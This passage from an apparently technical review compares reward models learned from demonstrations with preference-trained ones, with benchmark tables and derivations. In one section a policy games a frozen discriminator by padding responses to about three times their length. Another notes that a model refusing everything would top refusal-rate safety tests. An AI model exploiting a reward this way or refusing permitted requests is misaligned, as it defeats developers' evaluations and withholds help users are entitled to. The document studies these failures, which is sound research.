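| Hard | 49.4% | 46.6% | +2.8 |
| Average | 70.2% | 70.1% | +0.1 |

Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that their endogenous reward can surpass models trained on expensive preference data. The reported averages are effectively tied, at 70.2% for the endogenous reward and 70.1% for Skywork's model, and may not have been calculated the same way. Averaging the four subject scores gives about 71.5% for the endogenous reward but still 70.1% for Skywork's model. The endogenous reward is clearly ahead on Chat, which has few prompts, and barely better than guessing on mathematics and code. When the worse response has the more elaborate style, both models are slightly worse than guessing. Skywork's later 8B model reached 82.6% on the same benchmark.

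A more basic problem with using this result as evidence about demonstrations is that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with preference optimisation as well as demonstrations. This training probably contributed to the 91.2% on Safety, since a model trained only on web text seems unlikely to have learned when to refuse. One could test the claim by applying the same weights to the pretrained model and to the SFT model before any preference training. The settings also differ between benchmarks (a discount of 0.95 and no floor on the other pairwise tests), and the paper doesn't explain why. If the researchers chose them by looking at benchmark scores, the results are somewhat too high.

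Other results in the paper suggest that the score responds to instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues tested pairs that reflect the preferences of different professions. They put a description of one profession in the prompt, then scored every profession's pairs. The reward ranked 76.9% of the academic pairs correctly with the academic description, but only 32.0% with the description for literature and art. A model's probabilities thus contain a good deal of information about which response suits a given request, and a prompt can help extract it. On a benchmark of varied user preferences, the reward's average accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 56.9% when the researchers asked the same model directly which of two responses was better.

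### Results side by side

The scores below are comparable only within a test set, and even then the training runs differ in more than their data. "Explicit" means a separate reward model, and "implicit" means the log ratio of the trained model's probability to a reference model's.

| Test set | Training data | Model | Measure | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons of Reddit summaries | Demonstrations | 6.7B SFT model | Raw log probability | 54.3% | Stiennon and colleagues |
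| Human comparisons of Reddit summaries | Human preference pairs | 6.7B reward model | Explicit reward | 69.7% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Anthropic-HH | Demonstrations | Zephyr-7B-SFT | Log probability per token | 49.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Anthropic-HH | Demonstrations, then AI-labelled pairs | Zephyr-7B-DPO | Log probability per token | 50.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Demonstrations | Zephyr-7B, SFT | Implicit reward | 42.6% | Li and colleagues |
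| UltraFeedback | Demonstrations | Zephyr-7B, IRFT | Implicit reward | 55.6% | Li and colleagues |
| RewardBench | Demonstrations | Mistral-7B, SPIN, round 2 | Implicit reward | 38.9% | Zeng and colleagues |
| RewardBench | Demonstrations | Mistral-7B, round 2 | Explicit reward | 69.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| RewardBench | AI-labelled pairs | Mistral-7B, DPO | Implicit reward | 51.2% | Li, Zeng and colleagues |
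| RewardBench | AI-labelled pairs | Mistral-7B | Explicit reward | 71.2% | Li, Zeng and colleagues |
| RewardBench | AI-labelled pairs and demonstrations | Mistral-7B | Explicit reward | 72.6% | Li, Zeng and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | No reward training, but a preference-tuned base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Weighted endogenous reward | 70.2% | Li, Xu and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | Preference pairs | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit reward | 70.1% | Li, Xu and colleagues |

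## Whether a demonstration is really preferred to the model's own response

Demonstration-only training usually labels the demonstration as better than the model's own response, although no one has compared the two. The label is wrong whenever people would have preferred the model's response. Because the demonstration always gets the better label, a reward model can also fit every label by learning to recognise the demonstrator's writing.

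### Recognising the author

A reward model can do very well on its training pairs and still rank responses poorly. For example, suppose quality and style vary independently among the demonstrations and among the SFT model's responses, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Demonstrations average 0.2 higher than the model's responses on quality and 2 higher on style. The best discriminator weights each feature by the difference in averages, so its score is 0.2 × quality + 2 × style. It scores a random demonstration above a random model response 92% of the time.

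To rank two responses by the same model, what matters is the correlation ρ between the score and quality:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \frac{w_{\text{quality}}}{\sqrt{w_{\text{quality}}^2 + w_{\text{style}}^2}}$$

Here ρ is 0.10, and the discriminator picks the better of the two responses only 53% of the time. If the averages instead differed by 1 on quality and 0.5 on style, the discriminator would get only 79% of the demonstration–model pairs right but would rank the model's own responses correctly 85% of the time.

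Sun and van der Schaar built the method in *InverseRLignment* around this problem. Demonstrators are usually people or stronger models, they point out, so their text differs from the model's in choice of verbs, format and other details that say little about quality. They compared three choices of positive and negative examples for the discriminator:

| Name | Positive examples | Negative examples |
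|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | Demonstrations | Responses from the starting model |
| SFT-Demo | Demonstrations | Responses from the SFT model |
| Init-SFT | Responses from the SFT model | Responses from the starting model |

They expected Init-Demo to learn the demonstrator's habits, and SFT-Demo to be even worse. Fine-tuning brings the model closer to the demonstrator in quality, so authorship becomes easier to detect than a difference in quality. Init-SFT leaves the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training data. Its two sources are the same network before and after fine-tuning, so the discriminator has to learn what fine-tuning changed. The discriminator also trains on text from the SFT model, which writes the responses that the reward will later rank.

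For the experiments, GPT-4 wrote demonstrations for prompts from the harmless and helpful parts of Anthropic-HH. Its content filter blocked many of the harmless-task prompts, so 42,500 of them yielded only 25,600 demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Harmless task and Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, on the Helpful task. They then used each reward for best-of-N selection. On Harmless, a gold reward model scored the selected response above a response generated without random sampling at these rates:

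| Reward used for selection | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| SFT-Demo | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Init-SFT | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| Human preference pairs | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| Log ratio of SFT model to starting model | 62.6% | 77.4% | 83.5% |

A reward with no information would select responses at random, so its win rate would be the same at every N. With demonstrations as positives, the win rate falls steadily as N grows, so these two rewards favour responses that the gold model rates as more harmful. This is worse than the calculation above would predict from style alone, since style only dilutes the information about quality. Some feature of GPT-4's responses presumably accompanies harmful content when it appears in GPT-2's responses, but the experiments don't identify it.

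The last row needs no discriminator because the ideal Init-SFT reward can be computed directly from the two models' probabilities as log π_SFT − log π_0, where π_0 is the starting model. This is the implicit reward of an ordinary SFT model. It did slightly better than the trained discriminator but requires keeping both models in memory. The result is surprising given the 42.6% accuracy that Li and colleagues measured for SFT's implicit reward on UltraFeedback. But here one model wrote all the candidates and none could exceed 48 tokens, so length had much less influence.

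The log ratio also limits Init-SFT, because it rewards whatever fine-tuning made more common. A quality that the SFT model failed to pick up from the demonstrations gets no reward, while a stock apology that the model copied from GPT-4 gets as much as a real improvement that became more common by the same factor. Sun and van der Schaar accordingly describe the difference between the two sources as low, whereas they say there is none for preference pairs.

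Zeng and colleagues used essentially the same pairing as SFT-Demo in the first round of *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. Their reward ranked well over half of the RewardBench pairs correctly, so the pairing doesn't always fail. Their policy, a 7B model fine-tuned on the same kind of dialogue, was much closer to its demonstrator than GPT-2 is to GPT-4. The tests also differ. A preference for one author's style can help on many RewardBench pairs but not in best-of-N selection from a single model. Neither paper applies both tests to the same reward.

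One could also stop the discriminator from using most features of style. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reduced each response to eight numbers, including its length, the share of it devoted to various topics, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A discriminator using these features separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, with an AUC of 83% for answers addressed to adults and 91% for those addressed to children.

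Wiliński and colleagues then used the same reward to pick the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B and compared it with another of the 16, drawn at random. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the selected response in 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% interval, 54% to 62%). If the reward had agreed completely with a consistent judge, the selected response would have won all of them. They attribute the gap partly to the difference between the two tasks and partly to the 16 candidates being too similar for selection to help much.

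In the same paper, training failed even though the labels were probably right. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with DPO, using GPT-5.1's demonstrations as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones. The judge preferred the result to the original model in only 46.9% of non-tied comparisons. SFT on the same demonstrations reached 79.0%, so the judge evidently favored responses that resembled them. DPO starting from the SFT model reached 82.0%. The contrast helped once the model already wrote somewhat like the demonstrator, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that SFT-Demo should be worse than Init-Demo. But this evidence is only indirect, because DPO trains a policy rather than a separate reward model.

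### A comparison with human preference pairs

Sun and van der Schaar also asked GPT-4 to compare responses selected by the Init-SFT reward with responses selected by a reward trained on the human preference pairs in Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a response won only if GPT-4 chose it both times:

| Task | Init-SFT wins | Ties | Human-pair reward wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 42% | 35% | 23% |
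| Helpful | 32% | 30% | 38% |

Excluding ties, the Init-SFT reward won 65% of the Harmless comparisons and 45% of the Helpful ones. The lead on Harmless is much larger than sampling error. If the uncertainties printed in the paper are standard errors, the deficit on Helpful is a little over two standard errors, so it is less certain. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that their reward matches the preference-trained one without preference annotations.

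GPT-4 was not a neutral judge, because it had also written the demonstrations. The Init-SFT reward gives higher scores to responses that moved furthest towards GPT-4's text, and GPT-4 may rate text that resembles its own more highly. But on Harmless, the gold reward model also ranked Init-SFT ahead, even though gold models tend to favour preference-trained rewards. The lead on that task is thus unlikely to come only from the choice of judge.

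The human pairs may have put the preference-trained reward at a disadvantage. Anthropic's models wrote the responses in those pairs years before this experiment, whereas the candidates came from GPT-2 or Gemma after fine-tuning on GPT-4's text. Sun and van der Schaar count it as an advantage that preference pairs have no difference in authorship. That is true within a pair, but authorship differed greatly between the pairs and the candidates. The preference-trained reward therefore had to rank text unlike anything it had trained on, while the Init-SFT reward had trained on samples from the same model whose responses it ranked.

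The scores at large N are consistent with this. Between N = 30 and N = 50, the gold score of responses selected by the human-pair reward stayed at 2.06, while the score for Init-SFT rose from 2.27 to 2.33, though that rise is within the reported uncertainty. A reward accurate only on familiar text would stop improving the score once selection reached unusual responses.

To remove the preference dataset's disadvantage, people would have to label pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model. A developer without labellers can't get these labels, but can sample from their own model using only computing time. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison for someone choosing between an old preference dataset and new demonstrations from a strong model. It doesn't show that the demonstrations contain as much information about preferences as human comparisons of the same responses would.

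### When people prefer the model's response

Even a reward model that ignored authorship would learn to score worse text higher if the demonstrations were worse than the text it compared them with. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred a supervised model's summary to the Reddit poster's own in 43% of comparisons. For a model a tenth of the size that was trained on human feedback, the figure was 61%.

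If a developer labelled 10,000 such pairs by authorship alone, a human labeller would disagree with about 4,300 of the labels in the first case and 6,100 in the second. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human judgements. If labellers had, a fifth of the time, recorded the opposite of what they meant, careful readers would prefer the supervised model's summary in 38% of pairs rather than 43%.

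Errors from authorship labels are more harmful than random ones, because the label is the same whichever summary is better. Suppose that summaries are either complete or incomplete, that people always prefer a complete one to an incomplete one, and that they choose at random when both are of the same kind. Half of the human references are complete. The following made-up shares then reproduce the two preference rates:

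| | Supervised model | Feedback-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete summaries by the model | 36% | 72% |
| People prefer the model's summary | 43% | 61% |
| Pairs where only the reference is complete | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs where only the model's summary is complete | 18% | 36% |
| Learned reward for completeness | +0.58 | −0.94 |

The last row is the logarithm of the ratio between the two rows above it, because the reference counts as the winner in both. With the supervised model, the reward still ranks complete summaries above incomplete ones even though 43% of the labels are wrong, but with the feedback-trained model it ranks every complete summary below every incomplete one. Human labels on the same pairs would give the right order in both cases.

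Always labelling the demonstration as preferred rewards a given quality only if the demonstrators still show more of it than the model does. A model may have overtaken them on completeness but not on accuracy, and these labels would then teach the reward model to penalise completeness and favour accuracy. An overall preference rate can't reveal this. The possibility is a reason for caution about training for many rounds, since each improvement in the policy makes it more likely to surpass the demonstrators on some quality.

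In the Harmless experiment, the demonstrations may not have been better than the model's own responses. The gold reward model gave GPT-4's demonstrations an average score of 1.704 and the fine-tuned GPT-2's responses 1.785. By that measure, the SFT-Demo reward was trained to favour the slightly worse source. SPIN, which also treats the demonstration as the winner, started from the SFT model and scored 1.769 after three iterations, slightly below its starting score. The differences are small, and GPT-4's filter refused some test prompts, which may have affected GPT-4's average.

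Human-written references can be weak in other ways. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated the first three sentences of the article at 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the reference summary. The three sentences were about 50% longer, which accounts for part of the difference. A reward trained to favour those references would be learning from summaries that labellers rated below text copied from the article.

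In recent comparisons, evaluators mostly preferred language models' writing to human writing. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing who had written them, and usually scored the models' summaries higher than the human references. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), evaluators preferred the model's response to the human one in 66% of trials. The strongest result is from *LLUMI* (2026), a study of online mental health support, where participants preferred a model's revision to the original Reddit comment in 355 of 424 comparisons, or 84%. However, revising a human comment is easier than writing a response from scratch.

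Role-play is an exception. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) reports additional scenarios in which a language model judge consistently chose the model's reply less than half the time. Human-authored replies could still serve as the preferred response in a pair there.

None of these studies measures the preference rate for a model partway through demonstration-only training. Zeng and colleagues come closest, because they compared their one-billion-parameter policy with the larger model that supplied its demonstrations. A GPT-4o judge preferred the policy's summary 24% of the time after SFT and 33% by the end of training. If the judge was right, about a quarter of the authorship labels were wrong at the start and about a third at the end, so most were still right.

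### Preferences already in the demonstrations

Taking demonstrations from a stronger model avoids most of these labelling errors. But strong models have usually had preference training, so their text already reflects earlier comparisons. In other experiments, researchers selected the demonstrations using preference labels. Both practices make it hard to tell what a reward model could learn from demonstrations produced and selected without preference data.

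Li and colleagues used the chosen halves of Anthropic-HH pairs as demonstrations for RFT. Discarding the rejected responses doesn't discard the labels. Suppose the same model π₀ writes both responses in every pair and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r*. The distribution of chosen responses is then

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = 2\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_0}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\big]$$

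The factor of 2 appears because y can be either response in the pair. Dividing by π₀ leaves twice the chance that y beats a random alternative, which rises with r*. Given unlimited data, a reward model that learns to separate chosen responses from fresh samples of π₀ will therefore rank all responses correctly.

In the earlier example, the specific, vague and dangerous answers about sleep have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Their shares among the responses labellers choose from preference pairs are 0.124, 0.800 and 0.076. Dividing these shares by the model's probabilities gives 1.24, 1.00 and 0.76, which ranks the answers correctly. With an ordinary demonstrator who only replaced some vague answers with specific ones, the dangerous answer ranked above the vague one. The chosen responses are the ideal demonstrations for this kind of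 learning because the labellers' choices determine how often each answer appears.

The experiment didn't match this ideal, because Pythia wrote the contrasting responses and other models wrote the preference pairs. The learned reward could therefore still reflect differences in authorship. Success with the chosen responses from those pairs is also weak evidence that ordinary human answers would work as well.

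Li and colleagues scored every candidate response with a preference-trained reward model and kept the top 6%, which came to 10,000 responses. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the selected responses would average about two standard deviations above the mean. Not all of that difference reflects better writing, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so the filter would also have favoured prompts that tend to produce high scores.

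In the summarisation experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the demonstrations came from a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward fitted to human comparisons. If that training had reached its exact optimum, the log ratio of the model's probabilities to those of its own reference model would equal that reward, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. The exponential rule for demonstrators, which is doubtful for people, would then hold by construction. The learner still couldn't recover the reward exactly, because it compared the demonstrations with text from a smaller model instead of the reference model.

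In every experiment in this table, the demonstrations already contained preference information:

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Preference information already present |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RFT | Chosen responses from Anthropic-HH | Human labels, then a preference-trained filter |
| Li and colleagues, IRFT | UltraChat dialogues from OpenAI models | Preference training of those models |
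| Zeng and colleagues, summaries | Output of a 6.9B model | Human comparisons of summaries |
| Zeng and colleagues, dialogue | UltraChat dialogues from OpenAI models | Preference training of those models |
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 responses | Preference training of GPT-4 |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 responses | Preference training of those models, and of the model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness |

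A developer who only wants a usable reward may not care where the preferences came from. If GPT-5.1's responses carry preferences that somebody else paid to collect, the developer can conveniently get them without new labels. The origin matters more for tasks that no existing model does well. Sun and van der Schaar give the examples of doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions in health records, and conversations between customers and expert support staff. People produced those demonstrations in the course of their work, and no preference-trained model shaped or filtered them. None of the experiments in the table uses demonstrations of that kind.

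### A test with human-written demonstrations

Finding out what information demonstrations contain by themselves would require responses that people wrote and nobody ranked, and a model with no preference training. Stiennon and colleagues' work with Reddit summaries comes close. Posters wrote the summaries for their own readers, and the researchers filtered the data by criteria such as subreddit and summary length. The researchers' supervised models had trained only on general text and these summaries.

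Their dataset also includes human labels for about 21,500 comparisons between a poster's summary and one from a supervised model, the kind of pair that demonstration-only training constructs. One could train two reward models of the same size on these pairs, one with the human labels and the other with the poster's summary always labeled as preferred. The text would be identical, so any difference in accuracy would come from the labels. Training an Init-SFT reward on the same number of pairs would show how much leaving out the demonstrations helps.

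One could also train a reward model on human labels for the dataset's about 17,800 pairs in which one supervised model wrote both responses. Comparing it with the model trained on human labels for the mixed pairs would show whether differences in authorship harm the reward model even when the labels are right.

The main test should use held-out pairs in which both responses have the same author, so that a reward model can't use authorship to tell them apart. If two reward models disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, about 2,000 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. Holding out that many is realistic, though it would leave fewer single-author pairs for training.

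The comparison should also test each reward on held-out pairs of a poster's summary and a model's summary, and report accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the poster's and pairs where they preferred the model's. People preferred the supervised model's summary 43% of the time, so a reward that only recognises the author, and always favours the poster, would be 57% accurate overall. That could be mistaken for a modest ability to judge summaries.

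## Whether separation leads to better responses

Developers use a learned reward to pick the best of several new responses or to train a policy to write better ones. A reward that ranks held-out pairs correctly should help with both. But both uses mostly require the reward to compare responses from a single model, and training keeps changing what that model writes.

### Benchmark accuracy and later use

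Preference-trained reward models provide the broadest evidence on this question because there are so many of them. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. The model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote all the responses. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

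They then used 17 reward models to train that same model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The results fall into four groups (the two right-hand columns average different tests, so they are not comparable with each other):

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
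| Same model family as the policy, similar prompts (9) | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels (3) | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, different training prompts (2) | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead (3) | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first two groups, higher accuracy improved the policy only up to a point. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced as good a policy as one that scored 68.5, and both policies roughly matched one trained with DPO on preference data (60.3). The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, yet they barely improved the policy. Across the five reward models in the last two rows, a higher benchmark score always went with better selection and a worse policy after PPO. Malik and colleagues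 found similar patterns with RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench.

Demonstration-only methods avoid the mismatch that did the most harm in these experiments, because they take their comparisons from the policy itself and often start the reward model from the same network. Small differences in accuracy may also matter little. On the original RewardBench, the nine reward models in the first row scored between 76% and 86%, and another that scored 68% still improved the policy by 2.3 points. The Mistral-7B reward models trained on demonstrations and on preference pairs scored 69.8% and 71.2%, so both might be useful for training, although results for a different base model are only a rough guide.

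### A reward built from eight features

Wiliński and colleagues tested their eight-feature reward in training as well as in selection. They call the method PARED, for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. The features are a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from Gemma 3 27B (a Google model), the shares of five automatically identified topics, and the length in tokens. With z for these eight numbers, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a response is a demonstration, and the resulting reward, are

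$$D(z) = \sigma\big(w^\top P(z) + b\big), \qquad r = \log D(z)$$

where P(z) contains the eight features, their squares and their 28 pairwise products. This gives 44 weights that a developer can inspect. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations under separate instructions for adult and child users, and each audience has its own discriminator.

Wiliński and colleagues compare this with a pairwise loss on the full text, which could use the same pairs and would ideally recover the full log ratio. PARED can learn only what shows up in the eight features. If GPT-5.1 gets its facts right more often, the reward can reflect this only as far as Gemma's scores do. The reward also can't pick up quirks of punctuation or vocabulary unless they affect one of the features. Once the policy matches the demonstrations on the averages of all 44 terms, the best discriminator of this form gives every response a probability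 of one half.

Gemma's scores also bring in judgements that don't come from the demonstrations, so PARED is not a pure test of what demonstrations contain.

These discriminators recognised demonstrations with AUCs of 83% for adults and 91% for children, but the responses they selected from 16 candidates won only 58% of comparisons. The win rate was 54.1% for adults (95% interval, 49% to 59%) and 62.7% for children (57% to 68%), so selection may not have helped for adults.

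Wiliński and colleagues blame both the difference between the two tasks and the similarity of the candidates, even though they sampled the candidates with eight sets of instructions and several temperatures. One of their control experiments suggests another reason. When GPT-5.1 wrote both the demonstrations and the comparison responses, with neutral instructions for the latter, the AUC was only 68%, compared with about 87% when GPT-5.1 was paired with GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from differences between the two models rather than from the instructed behaviour.

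### Training with the reward

PARED did better in training. Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 demonstrations and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They refitted the discriminators throughout training, giving half the weight to the initial data and half to recent responses with their matching demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained policy with the model it was built from. The policies won these shares of the non-tied comparisons:

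| Training method | Starting point | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Original model | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemma's scores as the reward | Original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | Original model | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| DPO | SFT model | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Gemma's scores as the reward | SFT model | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED | SFT model | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, PARED after SFT beat SFT alone by 6.8 points, or more than three standard errors. The model could evidently still learn from the demonstrations after imitating them. The lead over DPO is less certain, at a little under two standard errors assuming the two results are independent.

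The rows for Gemma's scores use the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, without a discriminator. Using this reward after SFT made Qwen worse, so learning from the demonstrations how to weigh the features was useful. On the Gemma policy, the simple average beat PARED by 14 points. PARED still improved on SFT there and won 66% of non-tied direct comparisons with the SFT model, but most of the gain came from responses for children.

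A reward with so few features should also need less data, and the results on Qwen support this. With 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons against the original model, while PARED won 64.6% without SFT and 65.5% after it. In another experiment, which used UltraFeedback prompts and 4,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, SFT alone won 56.1%, while PARED won 71.7% without SFT and 66.6% after it.

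It is not clear why PARED improved the SFT model. During this training, Qwen's responses moved further from the demonstrations on the eight features taken together, with the measured distance rising from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the discriminators' AUC stayed close to 50%. The judge preferred responses that resembled the demonstrations less overall. The reward may have pushed the policy towards qualities that the judge favours for other reasons. Google made both the judge and the model that supplied the feature scores, so the two may have similar preferences.

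Wiliński and colleagues did not compare PARED with a reward trained on human preference pairs, although their prompts came from Anthropic-HH, which includes such pairs. Even the DPO runs used the demonstrations as chosen responses.

### How a frozen reward made responses longer

Refitting the discriminators mattered most because of length. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once and then trained the SFT version of Qwen against the frozen reward. Let ℓ be the length in tokens divided by 2,048. For adults, length contributed

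$$2.57\,\ell + 2.75\,\ell^2$$

to the log odds that a response was a demonstration, apart from its interactions with other features. A quadratic could peak at the typical length of a demonstration, but with both weights positive this one keeps rising. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds 2.36 to the log odds. A response that the discriminator had given a 50% chance of being a demonstration would then get 91%, before counting the interactions.

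The average response grew from 574 tokens early in training to 1,480 at the end, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The AUC fell to 7.6%, so the frozen discriminators scored a random response from the policy above a random GPT-5.1 demonstration about 92% of the time. But the judge preferred the policy to the original model in only 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone.

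With refitting, the policy could not keep exploiting length. Once its responses are longer than the demonstrations, extra length becomes a sign that the policy wrote the text, and the refitted reward stops favouring it:

| SFT-trained Qwen | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, early in training | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length, end of training | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
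| AUC near the end | 7.6% | 54% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate without the length feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Removing length from the features worked almost as well as refitting, but this requires the developer to know in advance which feature the policy will exploit. Refitting doesn't always matter. When training started from the original Qwen model, responses did not become excessively long under the frozen reward, and a direct comparison between the frozen and refitted versions was inconclusive.

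Other demonstration-only rewards may also overvalue length. Li and colleagues, too, fitted their RFT reward model only once, and if its score rose with length, a developer couldn't see this by checking a single named weight. Preference-trained rewards can have the same problem, as the one trained by Stiennon and colleagues did. But a developer can refit a demonstration-only reward on new policy samples without paying anyone to label them.

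### Demonstrations of refusals

The demonstration-only reward that Zeng and colleagues trained on UltraChat ranked RewardBench's Safety pairs no better than chance, perhaps because general conversation rarely calls for a refusal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead used 1,000 harmful instructions in each of seven categories, such as insults, physical harm and privacy. The language model wrote the demonstrations, each consisting of a few brief reasoning steps followed by a refusal. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each category using the method of Li and colleagues, then used these reward models to train the policy with GRPO.

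Their full method, DR-IRL, also gives some prompts more weight. If δ measures how much the model's response to a prompt differs from the demonstration, and δ̄ is the average for the category, the weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)}$$

multiplied by a second factor that is the same for the whole category. Two of the safety tests were StrongReject, which scores resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and a set of highly toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, where the score is the refusal rate:

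| | Llama 3.1 8B, StrongReject | Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | Qwen2 7B, StrongReject | Qwen2 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 47.9% | 0.38 | 47.5% |
| SFT | 0.47 | 50.7% | 0.50 | 58.5% |
| GRPO on preference data | 0.81 | 55.6% | 0.52 | 56.1% |
| GRPO with demonstration-only rewards | 0.89 | 67.5% | 0.60 | 72.0% |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 74.2% | 0.88 | 81.5% |

Rewards learned from demonstrations can therefore teach a model to refuse, and here they did so without lowering its mathematics scores. But the comparison with preference data is confounded, because the preference datasets cover helpfulness as well as safety, while the demonstrations are all refusals of harmful requests. The SFT baseline also used the broader data, so these results don't show how well the model would have done by imitating the 7,000 refusals.

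On Qwen, weighting the prompts raised the StrongReject score by 0.28, more than three times the gain from switching to demonstration-only rewards. That is surprising, because if δ lies between 0 and 1, the weight α can only range from 0.68 to 1.46. The category factor compares the average reward gap with and without outliers, so it should usually be close to 1. Variation between training runs may account for part of the gain. The paper is also inconsistent about the weights, describing prompts with a large α as easier in one passage and harder in another.

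The reward models ranked the demonstrated refusal above the model's own reply in 91.1% of pairs. All the prompts were harmful and all the demonstrations were refusals, so a reward model that had only learned to recognise refusals could do very well. Each category had 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, which may overlap.

A policy that refused everything would also score 100% on the three safety tests that measure refusal rates. The experiments don't test whether a trained policy answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a good assistant also has to do.

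### A critic that reasons

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a language model that reasons before it judges as the discriminator. In their method, RARO, one network plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees this answer next to the expert's and either picks the one it believes is the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards are

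$$R_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{expert's answer picked}] + \tau_c\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

$$R_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{policy's answer picked}] + \tau_p\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

A critic that would choose correctly with probability p gets an average reward of p for choosing and τ_c for declaring a tie, so it does best to declare a tie whenever p is below τ_c. Of the three values of τ_c tested on mathematics, 0.55 worked best. Allowing ties helps when the policy's answers become as good as the expert's. A critic that had to choose would then be guessing, which would make the policy's reward random, whereas a tie gives the policy a steady reward.

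Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: Countdown, where the model combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems; and writing poems. GPT-5 judged the poems against those of the experts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two:

| Method | Countdown, accuracy | DeepMath, accuracy | Poetry, wins against the expert |
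|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, up to three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The DPO baseline, like SPIN, used pairs made up of a demonstration and the model's own answer. It did no better than SFT on any of these tasks and clearly worse on DeepMath, so comparing the two was not enough by itself to improve on SFT. RARO did much better with the same demonstrations.

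RARO's lead over SFT comes partly from its reward and partly from reinforcement learning, which trains the model to reason before answering, as SFT on the experts' answers alone does not. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7%. Comparing RARO with training on a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong, is a better test of the reward because both methods train the model to reason. RARO scores 3.3 points lower on Countdown and 8.7 lower on DeepMath, which is roughly the accuracy lost by replacing a perfect check with a reward learned from demonstrations.

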